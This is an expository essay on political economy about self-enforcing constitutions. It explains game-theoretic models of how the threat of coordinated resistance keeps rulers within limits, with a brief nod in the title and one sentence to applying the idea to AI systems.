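# Self-enforcing constitutions: how the threat of joint resistance keeps rulers to the rules, and whether it could keep AI systems to them

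## Who enforces the rules on the ruler?

A self-enforcing constitution is one whose limits hold because the people with the power to break them expect to be worse off if they try. The idea comes from political economy, which studies politics with the tools of economics, and it addresses a problem that ordinary contracts don't have. If a builder takes a deposit and never turns up, the customer can sue. A court can order repayment, and if the builder ignores the order, court officers can seize his van. The state enforces the contract, and it is stronger than either party. A constitution is also a set of promises about who may do what, but the people who make those promises pay the judges and command the army, so there is no stronger party to force a president to obey the limits on his powers.

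Thomas Hobbes thought it nearly impossible to bind a ruler by law. In a passage of *Leviathan* (1651) quoted in Levinson's *Parchment and Politics* (2011), he argues that a sovereign who can make and repeal laws can free himself from any law that troubles him, so a promise to himself does not bind him. Lawyers usually reply that courts will hold him to the law. Levinson, a legal scholar, objects that this does not explain why the people with guns would obey judges, or why judges would want to stand in their way. He concludes that constitutional law must in some sense enforce itself, whether or not courts can strike laws down.

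If another guardian is placed above the courts, someone has to enforce the rules on that guardian too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), is about this regress. It starts from the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. Hurwicz points out that if every guard needs a guard, enforcement requires an infinite number of them, which is impossible in practice.

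He thought there was some hope of solving the problem. Some rules need no guardian, such as a parking lot's one-way rule when the exit slashes the tyres of anyone who drives out the wrong way. Some guardians are honest. If the supervisors of a corrupt agency are elected, voters can remove them, and the voters need no guardian of their own. Guards can also watch one another in a circle: guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3 as well as the treasure.

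The circle of guards is attractive because it needs no one at the top. But Hurwicz assumes that the watching works, and if two of three guards agree to split the treasure, the third can't stop them. James Madison raised the same problem in *The Federalist 49* (1788), a newspaper essay that most scholars attribute to him, written during the campaign to ratify the United States Constitution. Thomas Jefferson had proposed that any two of the three branches of government, by two-thirds votes, could call a convention to correct breaches of a constitution. Madison answered that this fails when two branches combine against the third.

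### Parchment barriers

Madison argued in *The Federalist 48* that marking the boundaries between legislature, executive and courts precisely would not be enough to keep each within them. Most of the American states had relied on such "parchment barriers", and he thought experience had shown that these were too weak.

Madison worried most about the legislature, though a modern reader might expect him to worry about the president. The legislature could tax the people and influence the pay of the other branches, and its powers were so hard to delimit that it could hide an encroachment inside complicated measures. The limits on executives and judges were clearer, so he thought their attempts to overreach would be obvious and would fail. Expecting them to fail requires a large assumption, that somebody will stop a breach once people see it.

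Madison's evidence came from two states. Virginia's constitution declared the three branches of government separate. But Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported that the executive and the judiciary depended on the legislature for their living, and that the legislature had often decided matters that belonged to the courts. In Pennsylvania, a body called the Council of Censors met in 1783 and 1784 to examine whether anyone had violated the state's constitution. It found that the legislature had passed a great many laws without first printing the bills for the public, had violated the right to trial by jury, and had changed judges' salaries that the constitution fixed. The executive had broken rules too, but Madison attributed most of those breaches to the war or to the legislature's wishes.

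The Council also matters because it was a real constitutional guardian that failed. In *The Federalist 50*, Madison found that leading censors had sat in the bodies under review, and that the Council split into the same two blocs on every question, however trivial. He knew of no ruling by the Council that had changed what the legislature did, and in one dispute, as he recalled, the legislature rejected the Council's reading and won. He conceded that a single experiment, made in somewhat peculiar circumstances, might not be conclusive, but he rejected blaming the failure on Pennsylvania's party rage, since any free state would have parties too. The Council had the authority to find breaches, but nobody behind it to act on its findings.

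### Power and opinion

The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why the many submit to the few who govern them, even though the many are stronger. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he argued that since force is always on the side of the governed, rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion he meant people's belief that the government serves their interest, that it has a right to rule, and that owners have a right to their property. He applied this to despots as well. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, by their opinion.

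Hume argued that even rule by fear depends on opinion. A tyrant's own strength can frighten only a few people, and any further power he has rests on his subjects' own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". A subject may therefore hate the tyrant but obey him because he expects everyone else to obey. If all the others are in the same position, the regime survives because each of them expects the rest to obey.

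Madison made much the same observation in *The Federalist 49*. He wrote that how far an opinion affects a man's conduct depends on how many others he thinks share it, and that human reason is "timid and cautious, when left alone". But he used the point to argue against frequent appeals to the people, not to develop a theory of popular resistance. He feared that such appeals would wear away the reverence that keeps a government stable and would leave the judgment to public passion. He wanted them available only for great and extraordinary occasions.

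*Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) gives a simpler, modern version of Hume's argument. It starts from the claim that a law, by itself, doesn't change what anyone gains or loses by their actions. A thief's prospects depend on how police, judges and jailers behave, and they could all have behaved the same way without the law. A statute is therefore "cheap talk", the game theorist's name for a statement that doesn't directly change payoffs, and it matters only if it changes what people expect of one another.

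Their example is a tax of 12.27 per cent with horrific penalties. Suppose that no such law exists but everybody acts as if it did. People pay because judges would jail them if they didn't. Judges and jailers enforce the tax because others would dismiss or jail them if they refused. Each person has a reason to go along as long as the others do, so no first enforcer is needed. This is Hurwicz's circle extended to the whole society, which makes it harder to corrupt than a circle of three guards, but it depends entirely on what people expect each other to do.

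The argument leaves out guilt and duty, which Mailath and colleagues openly set aside. Josh Chafetz made a related objection in his reply to Levinson. He argued that some of the commitment to constitutional limits may come from a felt moral obligation, which an account based on material interests will miss. That seems plausible, and an official who would be ashamed to break a rule needs less deterring. But a constitution that relied on shame alone would fail as soon as a ruler felt none, so we still need to explain what would deter such a ruler.

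### Equilibrium, coordination and free riding

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has exact terms for these situations. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing their own choice alone. Everyone driving on the right is one equilibrium and everyone driving on the left is another, because a driver who switched sides alone would risk a collision.

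A *coordination problem* arises when each person's best choice depends on what the others choose and more than one stable outcome is possible. Mailath and colleagues give the example of three friends choosing between a Bulgarian, a Catalan and a Dutch restaurant. They rank the food differently, but each would rather eat with the others than alone at a favourite place. Eating together at any of the three restaurants is therefore an equilibrium, and the friends' tastes don't determine which one they choose. If they usually follow the first friend's suggestion, they will go wherever that friend suggests, even though the suggestion doesn't change the food.

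Now suppose the restaurant has changed and each friend gets the new address in a private message. Each knows the address but not whether the others know it, so a cautious friend may still go to the old one. A group message that all three reply to removes the doubt. The new address is then *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

People can sometimes coordinate without any message. Two people who lose each other in a strange city and whose phones are dead may both head for the clock at the main station, because each thinks the other will think of it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a solution a *focal point*. A rule can be focal in the same way. People expect one another to act on it because it is prominent, even if it isn't the best rule available. In *Fundamental theory of institutions*, Myerson (2009) returns to Hurwicz's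 question with an account of enforcement in which focal points can play a role.

Resistance to a ruler can resemble the restaurant problem, but it can also be much harder to organise, as in a rent strike. Suppose a landlord adds an unlawful charge of £300 to every tenant's rent. Joining a strike costs a tenant £100 in trouble whether or not the strike succeeds, and a successful strike cancels the charge for every tenant, including those who didn't join.

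| Building | What the others do | Loss if the tenant joins | Loss if the tenant stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flats, strike needs both | The neighbour strikes | £100 | £300 |
| Two flats, strike needs both | The neighbour does not | £400 | £300 |
| 200 flats, strike needs 100 | 150 others strike | £100 | £0 |
| 200 flats, strike needs 100 | 20 others strike | £400 | £300 |

In the small building each tenant does best by matching the other. "I'll strike if you do" is sincere, and the only obstacle is doubt about the neighbour, so this is a coordination problem. In the large building a tenant does better by staying out in both cases shown, because the strike will succeed or fail without her. She would like the others to strike and to spend the evening at home. That is a *free-rider problem*, and Hurwicz discusses the same temptation in people who understate how much they want a public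 good so that others will pay for it. (The exception is the tenant who would be exactly the hundredth striker, and in a big building few can count on being that person.)

The two problems need different solutions. If tenants learn that their neighbours will certainly strike, the tenant in the small building will join them, but the tenant in the large one has a reason not to. Common knowledge and a focal rule can solve the small building's coordination problem. The large building's free-rider problem also requires a private reward for joining or a penalty for staying out. Suppose strikers in the large building shun those who sat out a successful strike, and being shunned feels like losing £150. Joining a strike of 150 others then costs a tenant £100, while staying out costs £150. This turns the free-rider problem back into a coordination problem, provided that the strikers actually shun those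 who stayed out.

Resistance tends to be a coordination problem in theories where the players are a few large groups that each decide as one, because each group's choice can change the outcome. Theories that treat individual citizens as the players tend to have free riders instead, since most citizens can't change the outcome.

### What "self-enforcing" means

A rule is *self-enforcing* when those with the power to break it keep it because, given what they expect others to do, keeping it serves them better. Hurwicz denied that an equilibrium is automatically self-enforcing, because the usual analysis compares only legal moves. For example, an honest bid may be the best bid an auction permits, but bribing the auctioneer may be better still. The test must therefore use what he called the true game, which includes illegal moves. For a constitution, this means that keeping the rules must serve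 the ruler better than any alternative, including jailing the judges or cancelling the election.

A rule can be self-enforcing and still monstrously unjust. Mailath and colleagues recall that for decades, in a substantial part of the United States, a black man who told a white man what he thought of him might well be hanged for it. The killing was murder under the written law. But a policeman who arrested the killers would probably have faced a jury that saw no crime, so nobody gained by enforcing the law on his own, and the unwritten rule against such speech held.

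It doesn't make the rule permanent either, because expectations can change. Mailath and colleagues report the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's argument that Americans have changed their basic constitutional rules three times in violation of the established procedures: at the founding, after the Civil War and during the New Deal.

A self-enforcing constitution has no enforcer from outside the system, but its police, courts and elections still need money. Where the sanction is joint resistance, people must be willing to resist even at a loss to themselves, and the ruler must believe that they are, though they seldom have to resist when the threat works.

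Rulers keep to the rules when someone would punish a breach, but scholars disagree about who that is. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, emphasizes citizens, who must solve a coordination problem before they can police their rights. Others emphasize officials, elites and the balance of power between them. Madison's remedy was closer to this second view. As Bednar (2002) describes it in *The Madisonian Scheme to Control the National Government*, rival branches would watch each other, with voters as the last check. Levinson objects that Madison never explained why rules about the structure of government should be any sturdier than the rights he had dismissed as parchment.

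A more sceptical view is that written limits do little by themselves to constrain rulers. Madison sometimes took this view too. In an October 1788 letter to Jefferson, which Levinson quotes, he predicted that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government into suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, "no written prohibitions on earth would prevent the measure". The same disagreement about written limits would apply to AI systems if people ever had to hold them to rules without an enforcer who could overrule them.

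## The coordination view: one ruler, two groups and the choice to resist

Weingast reduced the problem of policing a ruler to a game with three players: the ruler and two groups of subjects, A and B. The groups could be regions, religions or classes, and each decides as one. If the ruler oversteps his limits, the groups can stop him only by acting together.

The game belongs to a line of research on economic growth in which economists argue that few people will build or invest if a ruler can take whatever they produce. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, used the game in work on how federalism can protect markets. His 1997 article made it the basis of a general account of limited government, which he applied to stable democracies, to divided societies and to the English revolution of 1688.

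### The moves and the payoffs

The ruler moves first. He can keep to the rules, wrong both groups, wrong only A, or wrong only B. The groups see what he has done and then choose, at the same time, whether to *challenge* him or *acquiesce* (put up with it). A transgression fails only if both groups challenge.

In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) give a version of Weingast's game with numerical payoffs, which lets us work out what each player should do.

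| Outcome | Ruler | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler keeps to the rules and neither group challenges | 6 | 8 | 8 | 22 |
| The ruler wrongs both groups and succeeds | 12 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| The ruler wrongs only A and succeeds | 8 | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| Both groups challenge | 0 | 7 | 7 | 14 |

If the units are sacks of grain, the victim of a successful transgression loses 6 sacks. The ruler gets 3 of them, and the other 3 are wasted in the seizure. If he wrongs only A, he keeps 2 of his 3 and gives 1 to B. (Wronging only B gives the same numbers with A and B swapped.) A group that challenges loses 1 sack whether or not the challenge works, so a victim that challenges alone ends up with 1 sack instead of 2.

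The last row applies even to a ruler who has done nothing wrong, because the two groups are strong enough to throw him out anyway. But each would end up with 7 instead of 8, so neither has a reason to try. This matters because fear of resistance can only restrain a ruler if he can avoid the resistance by keeping to the rules.

### When the ruler wrongs both groups

Suppose the ruler has wronged both groups and A has to decide what to do. If A acquiesces, it gets 2 whatever B does. If A challenges, it gets 7 if B challenges too and 1 if B doesn't. Let p be the probability, in A's judgment, that B will challenge. On average, challenging then brings A

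7p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 6p,

which is at least 2 when p is at least 1/6. A gains 5 sacks if the challenge works and loses 1 if it doesn't, so A can accept odds of five to one against.

Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria in which each group picks a single course. In one, both groups challenge. In the other, both acquiesce, and neither can do better by challenging alone. The two-flat rent strike had the same structure. Both groups would rather resist together, and they fail to do so only if each is nearly certain that the other will not resist.

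The threshold is as low as one-sixth because A gives up only 1 sack to challenge the ruler in this example. If A has to give up c sacks instead, it needs a probability of at least c/6 that B will join. At 3 sacks, that is a 50% chance. A ruler who jails the families of rebels raises c, and then a smaller doubt about the other group is enough to stop each group from challenging.

The ruler is restrained only if the groups are likely enough to challenge him together. Let q be the probability that both challenge. If he wrongs both groups, he gets nothing if they both challenge and 12 otherwise, an average of 12(1 − q). Keeping to the rules gives him a certain 6. A risk-neutral ruler, who considers only the average payoff, therefore holds back when q is at least 1/2. If each group independently challenges half the time, they challenge together only a quarter of the time, and the ruler still gains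 on average by wronging them. Each would have to challenge about 71 per cent of the time to give him an even chance of failure.

### Divide and conquer

The ruler has a better plan than wronging everyone. He can wrong A and share the gains with B.

B then gets 9 by standing aside, whether or not A challenges. If it challenges, it gets 7 when A also challenges and 8 when A doesn't, so a self-interested B never helps in a single round. A can work this out. It would resist if it thought there were a one-in-six chance of B's help, but there is no chance, so A acquiesces and keeps 2 sacks instead of 1.

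Unlike the choice of one free-riding tenant in the 200-flat building, B's help decides whether the transgression fails. B withholds it because B is better off if the transgression succeeds. Assuring B that A will certainly challenge does not change this. Cason and Mui point out that a self-interested beneficiary's promise to resist is not credible, so on standard assumptions letting the groups talk first should make no difference in a single round either.

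If the game is played only once, the ruler doesn't need to pay B, only to leave B alone. Even if he kept all 3 sacks, B would get 8 by standing aside and 7 by helping, so B would still stand aside. The payment matters only if the game is repeated.

Together, A and B would still gain by resisting, since they would have 14 sacks instead of 11. A could offer B 2.5 of its 7 sacks in return for helping, which would leave A with 4.5 and B with 9.5, both better off than under the ruler's plan. But A would pay after the ruler had lost, when A no longer needed B and could break its promise. If A paid in advance, B could take the sacks and still not resist. A contract wouldn't help, since the ruler would have to enforce it. The game leaves out such payments, which seems a fair simplification for groups that don't already trust each other.

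The ruler safely gets 8 sacks by wronging one group and only 6 by keeping to the rules, so in a single round he always wrongs somebody. The threat of joint resistance still affects whether he wrongs one group or both. Wronging both gets him 12 sacks, or nothing if both resist. If the chance that both resist is exactly 1/3, he expects 12 × 2/3 = 8 sacks, the same as from wronging one group, so at any higher chance he does better to divide and conquer by wronging only one.

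A risk-neutral ruler gains 2 sacks by wronging one group and stands to lose 6 if both resist, so a 1/4 chance of joint resistance is enough to deter him. Deterring him from wronging both groups takes a 1/2 chance. But a self-interested beneficiary would not resist, so the ruler would face no risk. He might face some if the beneficiary disliked the oppression enough to resist it at a loss.

The single-round game therefore has three equilibria in which no player chooses at random. In one, the ruler wrongs both groups and neither resists. In the other two, he wrongs one group and pays the other. The outcome in which he keeps to the rules isn't an equilibrium, even though it has the highest total payoff in the table.

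Cason and Mui give Mobutu, the former ruler of the Congo, as an example of a ruler who governed this way. They cite an argument by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that divide and conquer lets rulers like him pursue policies that damage the whole society without meeting an effective challenge. The tactic also works on a smaller scale. A defendant who faces several plaintiffs can offer them different settlements and so pay less than their joint claims are worth. A firm can give some of its unions good terms and others poor ones. When several American airlines used bankruptcy courts to force concessions from particular unions, some of the unions formed a joint organisation, Airline Workers United, to counter the tactic.

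### What changes when the game repeats

Weingast solves the beneficiary problem by relying on the fact that rulers and their subjects usually deal with each other for years. B has a reason not to profit from A's loss, because B may need A's help later.

How much that matters depends on how much B values future payoffs. The *discount factor*, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth now. If d is 0.9, ten sacks in the next round are worth nine today, and ten sacks in the round after that are worth 8.1. A patient group has a high d. A group that thinks the ruler may fall before the next round, or that plans to emigrate, has a lower one. If d is 0, the group cares only about the present and behaves as it would in a single round. One sack in every future round is worth d + d² + d³ + …, or d/(1 − d), sacks today.

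Weingast's solution uses *trigger strategies*, in which a player cooperates until someone fails to cooperate and then withdraws for good. de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, use the harshest kind, the "grim trigger", which never forgives. As Cason and Mui set them out, the strategies in the resistance game are these:

- The ruler keeps to the rules as long as neither group has ever acquiesced in a transgression. Once either has, he wrongs both groups in every round.
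- Each group challenges every transgression, including one that pays it, as long as the other group has always done the same. Once the other group has acquiesced in one, it acquiesces in everything.

Now suppose the ruler tries to wrong A and pay B. If B stands aside, it gets 9 in this round. But A will never help B again, and the ruler, who knows this, will wrong them both from then on. B therefore gets 2 in every later round. If B helps A, it gets 7 now and 8 in every later round, because the limits hold. B does at least as well by helping if

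9 + 2d/(1 − d) ≤ 7 + 8d/(1 − d).

Collecting terms gives 2 ≤ 6d/(1 − d). B gives up 2 sacks today to save 6 in every future round. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 2 − 2d ≤ 6d, so d must be at least 1/4.

| Discount factor d | B's total if it stands aside | B's total if it helps A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 79 |

The strategies form an equilibrium only if nobody else can gain by departing from them either. A victim can't, since it gets 7 by challenging alongside the other group and 2 by acquiescing, even before counting future payoffs. The ruler would get nothing by transgressing and 6 by keeping to the rules. If cooperation has already broken down, a group that challenges alone only loses another sack, so each group does best to carry out the punishment, given what the others are doing. The ruler never transgresses in this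 equilibrium, so the groups never have to challenge him.

### How demanding is the threshold?

Whether a discount factor of 1/4 is easy to reach depends on the length of a round, which the game doesn't fix. If a round lasts a year, it is very easy, since only a remarkably impatient person would value a sack of grain next year at a quarter of a sack today. But if a ruler gets a real opportunity to overstep his limits only once in twenty years, a d of 1/4 corresponds to discounting the future at about 7 per cent a year, which is not unusual.

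The threshold also depends on the payoffs. Suppose that challenging costs c, the ruler pays the beneficiary s, and a victim loses L in each round. The same calculation then gives

d ≥ (c + s) / (c + s + L).

With c = 1, s = 1 and L = 6, the threshold is 2/8, or 1/4. If the ruler paid B nothing, it would fall to 1/7, so the payment works by raising the patience B needs before it will help. If the ruler gave B all 3 of the sacks he gained, the threshold would rise to 0.4, but he would gain nothing from the transgression. He can raise the threshold further by making resistance more dangerous. If challenging him cost 5 sacks instead of 1, with the payment back at 1, the threshold would be 1/2.

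The punishment also doesn't need to be endless. Suppose a group that stood aside were left unprotected for one round, and everyone then returned to the rules. B would compare the 2 sacks it gives up today with 6 sacks in the next round alone, and it would help if d were at least 1/3. De Figueiredo and Weingast use the grim trigger partly because it is simple to analyse, and they note that punishments of limited length give similar results in their model.

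A weakness of the trigger strategies is that the punishment hurts the victim as well as the group that betrayed it. After B stands aside once, both groups get 2 sacks a round for ever. Both would be better off if they agreed to forget the betrayal and resist together next time. But if B expects A to forgive it straight away, B can take 9 sacks now and 8 from the next round on, which beats helping at any discount factor. To be deterred, B has to believe that A will keep punishing it even though A suffers too.

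Even if the players know when the game will end, the ruler can keep to the rules in every round but the last, when he will still wrong somebody. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a known ending makes cooperation unravel. Each player cheats in the last round because there is no future to protect, so nobody can be rewarded or punished for what they did in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the start. The resistance game avoids this because its single round has several equilibria, as Cason and Mui explain with a result by Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna. If B has helped A, the players can settle in the last round on the equilibrium that favours B, which gives it 9 sacks. If B has stood aside, they can settle on the one in which the ruler wrongs both groups, which gives B 2. That difference of 7 can make up for the 2 sacks B gives up by helping.

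### More groups and less information

Few countries contain exactly two groups. De Figueiredo and Weingast study cooperation among any number of players, but in a different game. In it, the states of a federation decide whether to contribute to something they all use, such as a common defence. A state that contributes gives up 1 unit, and its contribution produces a larger benefit that all the states share equally. Each state would rather let the others contribute.

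They find that trigger strategies can sustain cooperation, but that this gets harder as the number of states grows, the benefits shrink, and the states care less about the future. If each contribution produces a benefit of 2, their formula implies that three states need a discount factor of at least 0.25, six need 0.4, and a hundred need just under 0.5. A state in a large federation gets back very little of its own contribution, so it gains more by shirking.

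We shouldn't apply these figures to resistance, where a single missing group may be enough to let the ruler win. The paper's basic model assumes that every state can see who contributed and who shirked, and cooperation becomes harder to sustain if they can't. Weingast's trigger strategies also depend on this kind of information. B has to recognise that the ruler has wronged A, and A has to be able to tell whether B stood aside. If a ruler can disguise a transgression as an ordinary tax, or if A mistakes B's failed attempt to help for a betrayal, the strategies may fail even among patient groups.

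The federal model also drops the assumption that all the groups are alike. If some states would find it harder than others to leave the federation, the national government takes more from them. The ruler in Weingast's game would presumably pick a group in a similar position as the victim.

### The ruler can use repetition too

Weingast showed that when the game is repeated, the two groups can use the past to reward and punish each other. Cason and Mui object that he didn't consider how the ruler can also use it to punish a beneficiary who refuses to cooperate with the ruler.

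They describe a ruler who begins by wronging A and paying B. If B stands aside, the ruler continues and B keeps its income. If B helps A resist, the ruler makes B the victim in the next round and offers the payment to A. If A accepts, B remains the victim from then on. The ruler gives up and keeps to the rules only if A resists too when offered the payment.

With these payoffs, helping looks like a very bad idea for B. If B is patient, with a discount factor of 0.9, standing aside brings it 9 in every round, for a discounted total of 90. If B helps and A doesn't return the favour, B gets 7 once and then 2 a round, which totals 25. Even if A returns the favour, B gets 7 in each of the first two rounds and 8 a round after that, or about 78 in total. So B has no selfish reason to help here, however loyal A is. Cason and Mui conclude that a beneficiary would take the risk only if it wants the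 oppression to fail for its own sake, is patient enough, and thinks A is likely to feel the same way. In their laboratory experiments, rulers did often turn on beneficiaries who had resisted.

Oppression can last even if the ruler never threatens B. Suppose he wrongs A in every round, whatever has happened before, and A and B acquiesce in this but would both challenge him if he ever wronged both of them. This is also an equilibrium. A gains nothing by resisting alone. B gets 9 a round, the most it can get in this game. The ruler gets 8 a round and would get nothing if he wronged B too. Limited government requires the groups to have some patience, but this equilibrium holds however impatient they are, as does one in which the ruler wrongs both groups in every round and neither resists.

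B faces the same choice, with the same sacks at stake, in Weingast's good equilibrium and in this bad one. The difference is what B expects to happen after it stands aside. It expects to become a victim itself and get 2 sacks a round in the good equilibrium, but to go on collecting 9 in the bad one. Suppose that helping A would restore the limits for good, but that B is unsure which of the two futures would follow if it stood aside. With a discount factor of 0.9, B should help if it sees at least a 17 or 18 per cent chance of becoming a victim. With a discount factor of 0.5, that threshold rises to 43 per cent.

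B's safety in the bad equilibrium also depends on A, the group whose oppression B has been benefiting from. The ruler would like to wrong both groups, since that would bring him 12 sacks instead of 8, and he holds back only because A and B would then resist together. In the game A would help, because 7 sacks are better than 2 and the game leaves out resentment. A real group in A's position might resent B enough to refuse. If B thought so, it would have a selfish reason to help A before the ruler turned on them both.

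I think the best reply to Cason and Mui's objection is to claim less for the model. Weingast's trigger strategies show that self-interested groups can keep a ruler to the rules, even though he can try to buy one of them off and no higher authority constrains him. This result is useful because the single-round game suggests that they can't.

That doesn't mean they will, because repeated games usually have many equilibria. Results known as *folk theorems* show that if the players are patient enough, almost any division of the payoffs can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself however the others play. De Figueiredo and Weingast meet the same difficulty in their federal model, where any division of the gains between the national government and the states can last. In the resistance game, a group can guarantee itself only 2 sacks a round, by acquiescing,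 so almost any outcome between freedom and misery can be an equilibrium.

The model shows that limited government is possible, but is not by itself a reason to expect it. It fits both a country whose ruler respects everyone's rights and one whose ruler exploits one region and pays another not to resist, so finding either kind of country doesn't test it. The thresholds are more useful for testing the model, because they imply that limits should be harder to sustain where resistance is dangerous or where the groups don't expect to share a future.

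Weingast writes that the citizens' problem has asymmetries that are "difficult to resolve in a decentralized manner", so groups may not easily find the good equilibrium on their own. The asymmetry between victim and beneficiary is a clear example. Even if both groups are patient, B will help A only if it expects A to help it in return and expects the ruler to turn on it if it doesn't help. A public rule that treats a wrong to either group as a wrong to both might give B those expectations.

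## How a public rule makes joint resistance possible

A written rule can change what each group expects the other to do, even though it gives neither group more soldiers or grain. Suppose the ruler sends men into region A to collect a new levy. People in region B may take it for an ordinary tax, a fine for unpaid taxes or robbery. Even if they think it is robbery, they don't know whether A's people expect them to see it that way. If a public charter forbids any levy that the assembly hasn't approved, B only has to find out whether the assembly approved this one, and A knows that B can find out.

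It helps to settle the rule before anyone breaks it. Once the ruler has wronged A and paid B, B has a reason to decide that the levy was lawful. Beforehand, neither group knows which of them he will wrong, so each may want a rule that protects both. But groups don't always agree on a rule in calm times. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, note that constitutions typically become focal points in a crisis, when citizens settle which features are worth defending.

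### Coordination without a contract

The political theorist Russell Hardin argued that a constitution is better understood as a coordination device than as a contract. A contract often needs an enforcer because either party may be tempted to break it, as when a builder keeps the deposit without doing the work. In Hardin's view, a constitution is more like the rule of driving on the right, which people mostly follow without an enforcer. This also explains how a constitution can guide people who never agreed to it, just as the driving rule guides drivers who didn't choose it.

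The comparison fits the citizens better than the ruler. The ruler would gain by breaking the rules if nobody stopped him, so he is more like the builder. The constitution restrains him only by coordinating the people who can stop him.

Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* starts with a parlour game. Strangers wearing name tags sit in a circle, and each writes down one player's name. If they all write the same name, they get $100 each and the named player gets $200. Otherwise they get nothing. Just before they write, an outsider puts a crown on one player's head. The crown doesn't change the prizes, but everyone can see it, so they may well all name the player wearing it.

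Suppose instead that each player gets $100 every time anyone writes his name. They will all write their own names, and the crown makes no difference. Similarly, a constitutional text gives a self-interested beneficiary no reason to help in the single-round resistance game, where standing aside always leaves him better off, but it can make a difference in the repeated game.

Myerson then imagines an island where people meet in random pairs each day and both want the same prize. If one claims it and the other leaves, the claimant gets it, but if both claim it, they fight and both lose. When nobody knows who should give way, the losses from fighting cancel out, on average, the full value of the prizes. The islanders can avoid this by choosing a leader who announces each morning who should claim what. The leader needs no police, because an islander told to leave expects the other to claim the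 prize and would only lose by fighting.

The islanders could choose their leader by an election or a chess tournament, as long as everyone knows the method. They could also limit his authority to half the island, or remove him if he oversteps his authority. Everyone would ignore his announcements after his removal. His office and its limits exist because the islanders expect one another to respect them. In Myerson's terms, a political institution is a focal equilibrium of a more basic game.

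A leader may even want such limits. If he can reassign a prize after someone has spent money improving it, nobody will spend the money, and he will have less to take. But Myerson's leader is easier to restrain than Weingast's ruler, because the leader has no army and the islanders lose nothing by ignoring him.

### Why punishers need a shared verdict

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) ask why people would punish someone for wronging somebody else, when punishing usually means giving something up. Their model has one seller and two buyers, though they say the seller could equally be a sovereign and the buyers citizens. The buyers pay in advance and no court can make the seller deliver, so they can punish him only by refusing to buy from him in the next period.

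Suppose two buyers each pay a seller £100 for goods that cost him £60 to supply, and a pound in the next period is worth 90p today. If he cheats one buyer, he saves £60. If only that buyer boycotts him, he loses £40 of profit in the next period, worth £36 today, so he gains by cheating. If both buyers boycott him, he loses profit worth £72 today and would have done better to deliver.

But the buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating. A delivery two days late is worthless to one, whose factory keeps no stock, but doesn't bother the other, who has a full warehouse. Neither knows the other's business well enough to judge its complaints. They need an institution, such as a merchant guild or a court, that publicly rules on whether each delivery was wrongful. If both consult the same one, each can expect the other to boycott in the same cases.

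Buyers must also want to join the boycott. Suppose the goods are worth £200 to a buyer, and in each period there is a one-in-four chance that the seller can cheat that buyer. If nothing deters the seller, a buyer gains £50 a period on average. If the threat of a boycott deterred all cheating, the average gain would be £100. Now suppose the public rule covers only half of what a buyer regards as cheating, which makes the average gain £75. When the seller cheats buyer A, buyer B gives up £50 by boycotting for one period. In return, B keeps protection worth £25 in each later period, or £225 in total today. With these numbers, boycotting would be worthwhile for B even if the rule covered little more than a ninth of what B regards as cheating.

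Starting the system is harder. A has to boycott once alone and once with B, which costs it £95 in today's money, and B might never join. If A thinks B has a 50 per cent chance of joining, A needs a rule that covers about 47 per cent of its own concerns. But B will stay out if the rule suits only A.

By boycotting, the unharmed buyer, B, also shows A that it still finds the rule worth defending. If B failed to boycott, A would conclude that B had given up on the rule and would stop boycotting too, and the seller would go back to cheating both of them. This resembles the trigger strategies in the repeated resistance game, but in Hadfield and Weingast's model A stops because it has learned that its own boycotts will no longer work. They rule out strategies in which people punish those who fail to punish, because it is hard to explain why anyone would adopt them.

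The model leaves out a ruler's best tactic, which is to bribe some people not to resist. The seller never offers B a discount to keep buying, so the model can explain why an unharmed buyer might help punish the seller, but not whether that buyer would refuse such a discount.

It also assumes that a boycott needs everyone. With more buyers, each could leave the boycotting to others, like a tenant in the 200-flat building. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge this but suspect that a free rider would still lose something, because people who saw him stay out would lose confidence in the rule. That is plausible in a guild where everyone knows who took part, but in a country of millions hardly anyone would notice one person staying at home.

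### What keeps the punishers willing

Lawyers usually defend clear, general and stable laws because they are fair or because people need to know how to stay out of trouble. Hadfield and Weingast argue that clarity, generality and stability also help keep people willing to punish violations.

A rule has to be public and clear enough to give one answer. Suppose buyer B doesn't join buyer A's boycott of a seller. If the seller's act was clearly wrongful, A learns that B no longer supports the rule. If the case was ambiguous, A can't tell whether B has stopped supporting the rule or read it differently. A few such misunderstandings could end boycotts that both buyers still want, so Hadfield and Weingast expect legal systems to have a single authority that settles doubtful cases, such as a supreme court or the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland. They suspect that a system can survive only a little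 ambiguity, because each buyer has to predict both what the authority will decide and what the other buyer will predict.

The rule also has to be general, because B has no reason to defend a rule that protects only A. A doesn't know what B will need in future, so abstract principles are more likely to attract B's support than a list of A's past complaints.

The buyers, who might have to punish the seller, need the rule to stay the same for much longer than he does. He needs it to hold only from the time he acts until the others judge him, whereas a boycott hurts the buyers now and benefits them over many years.

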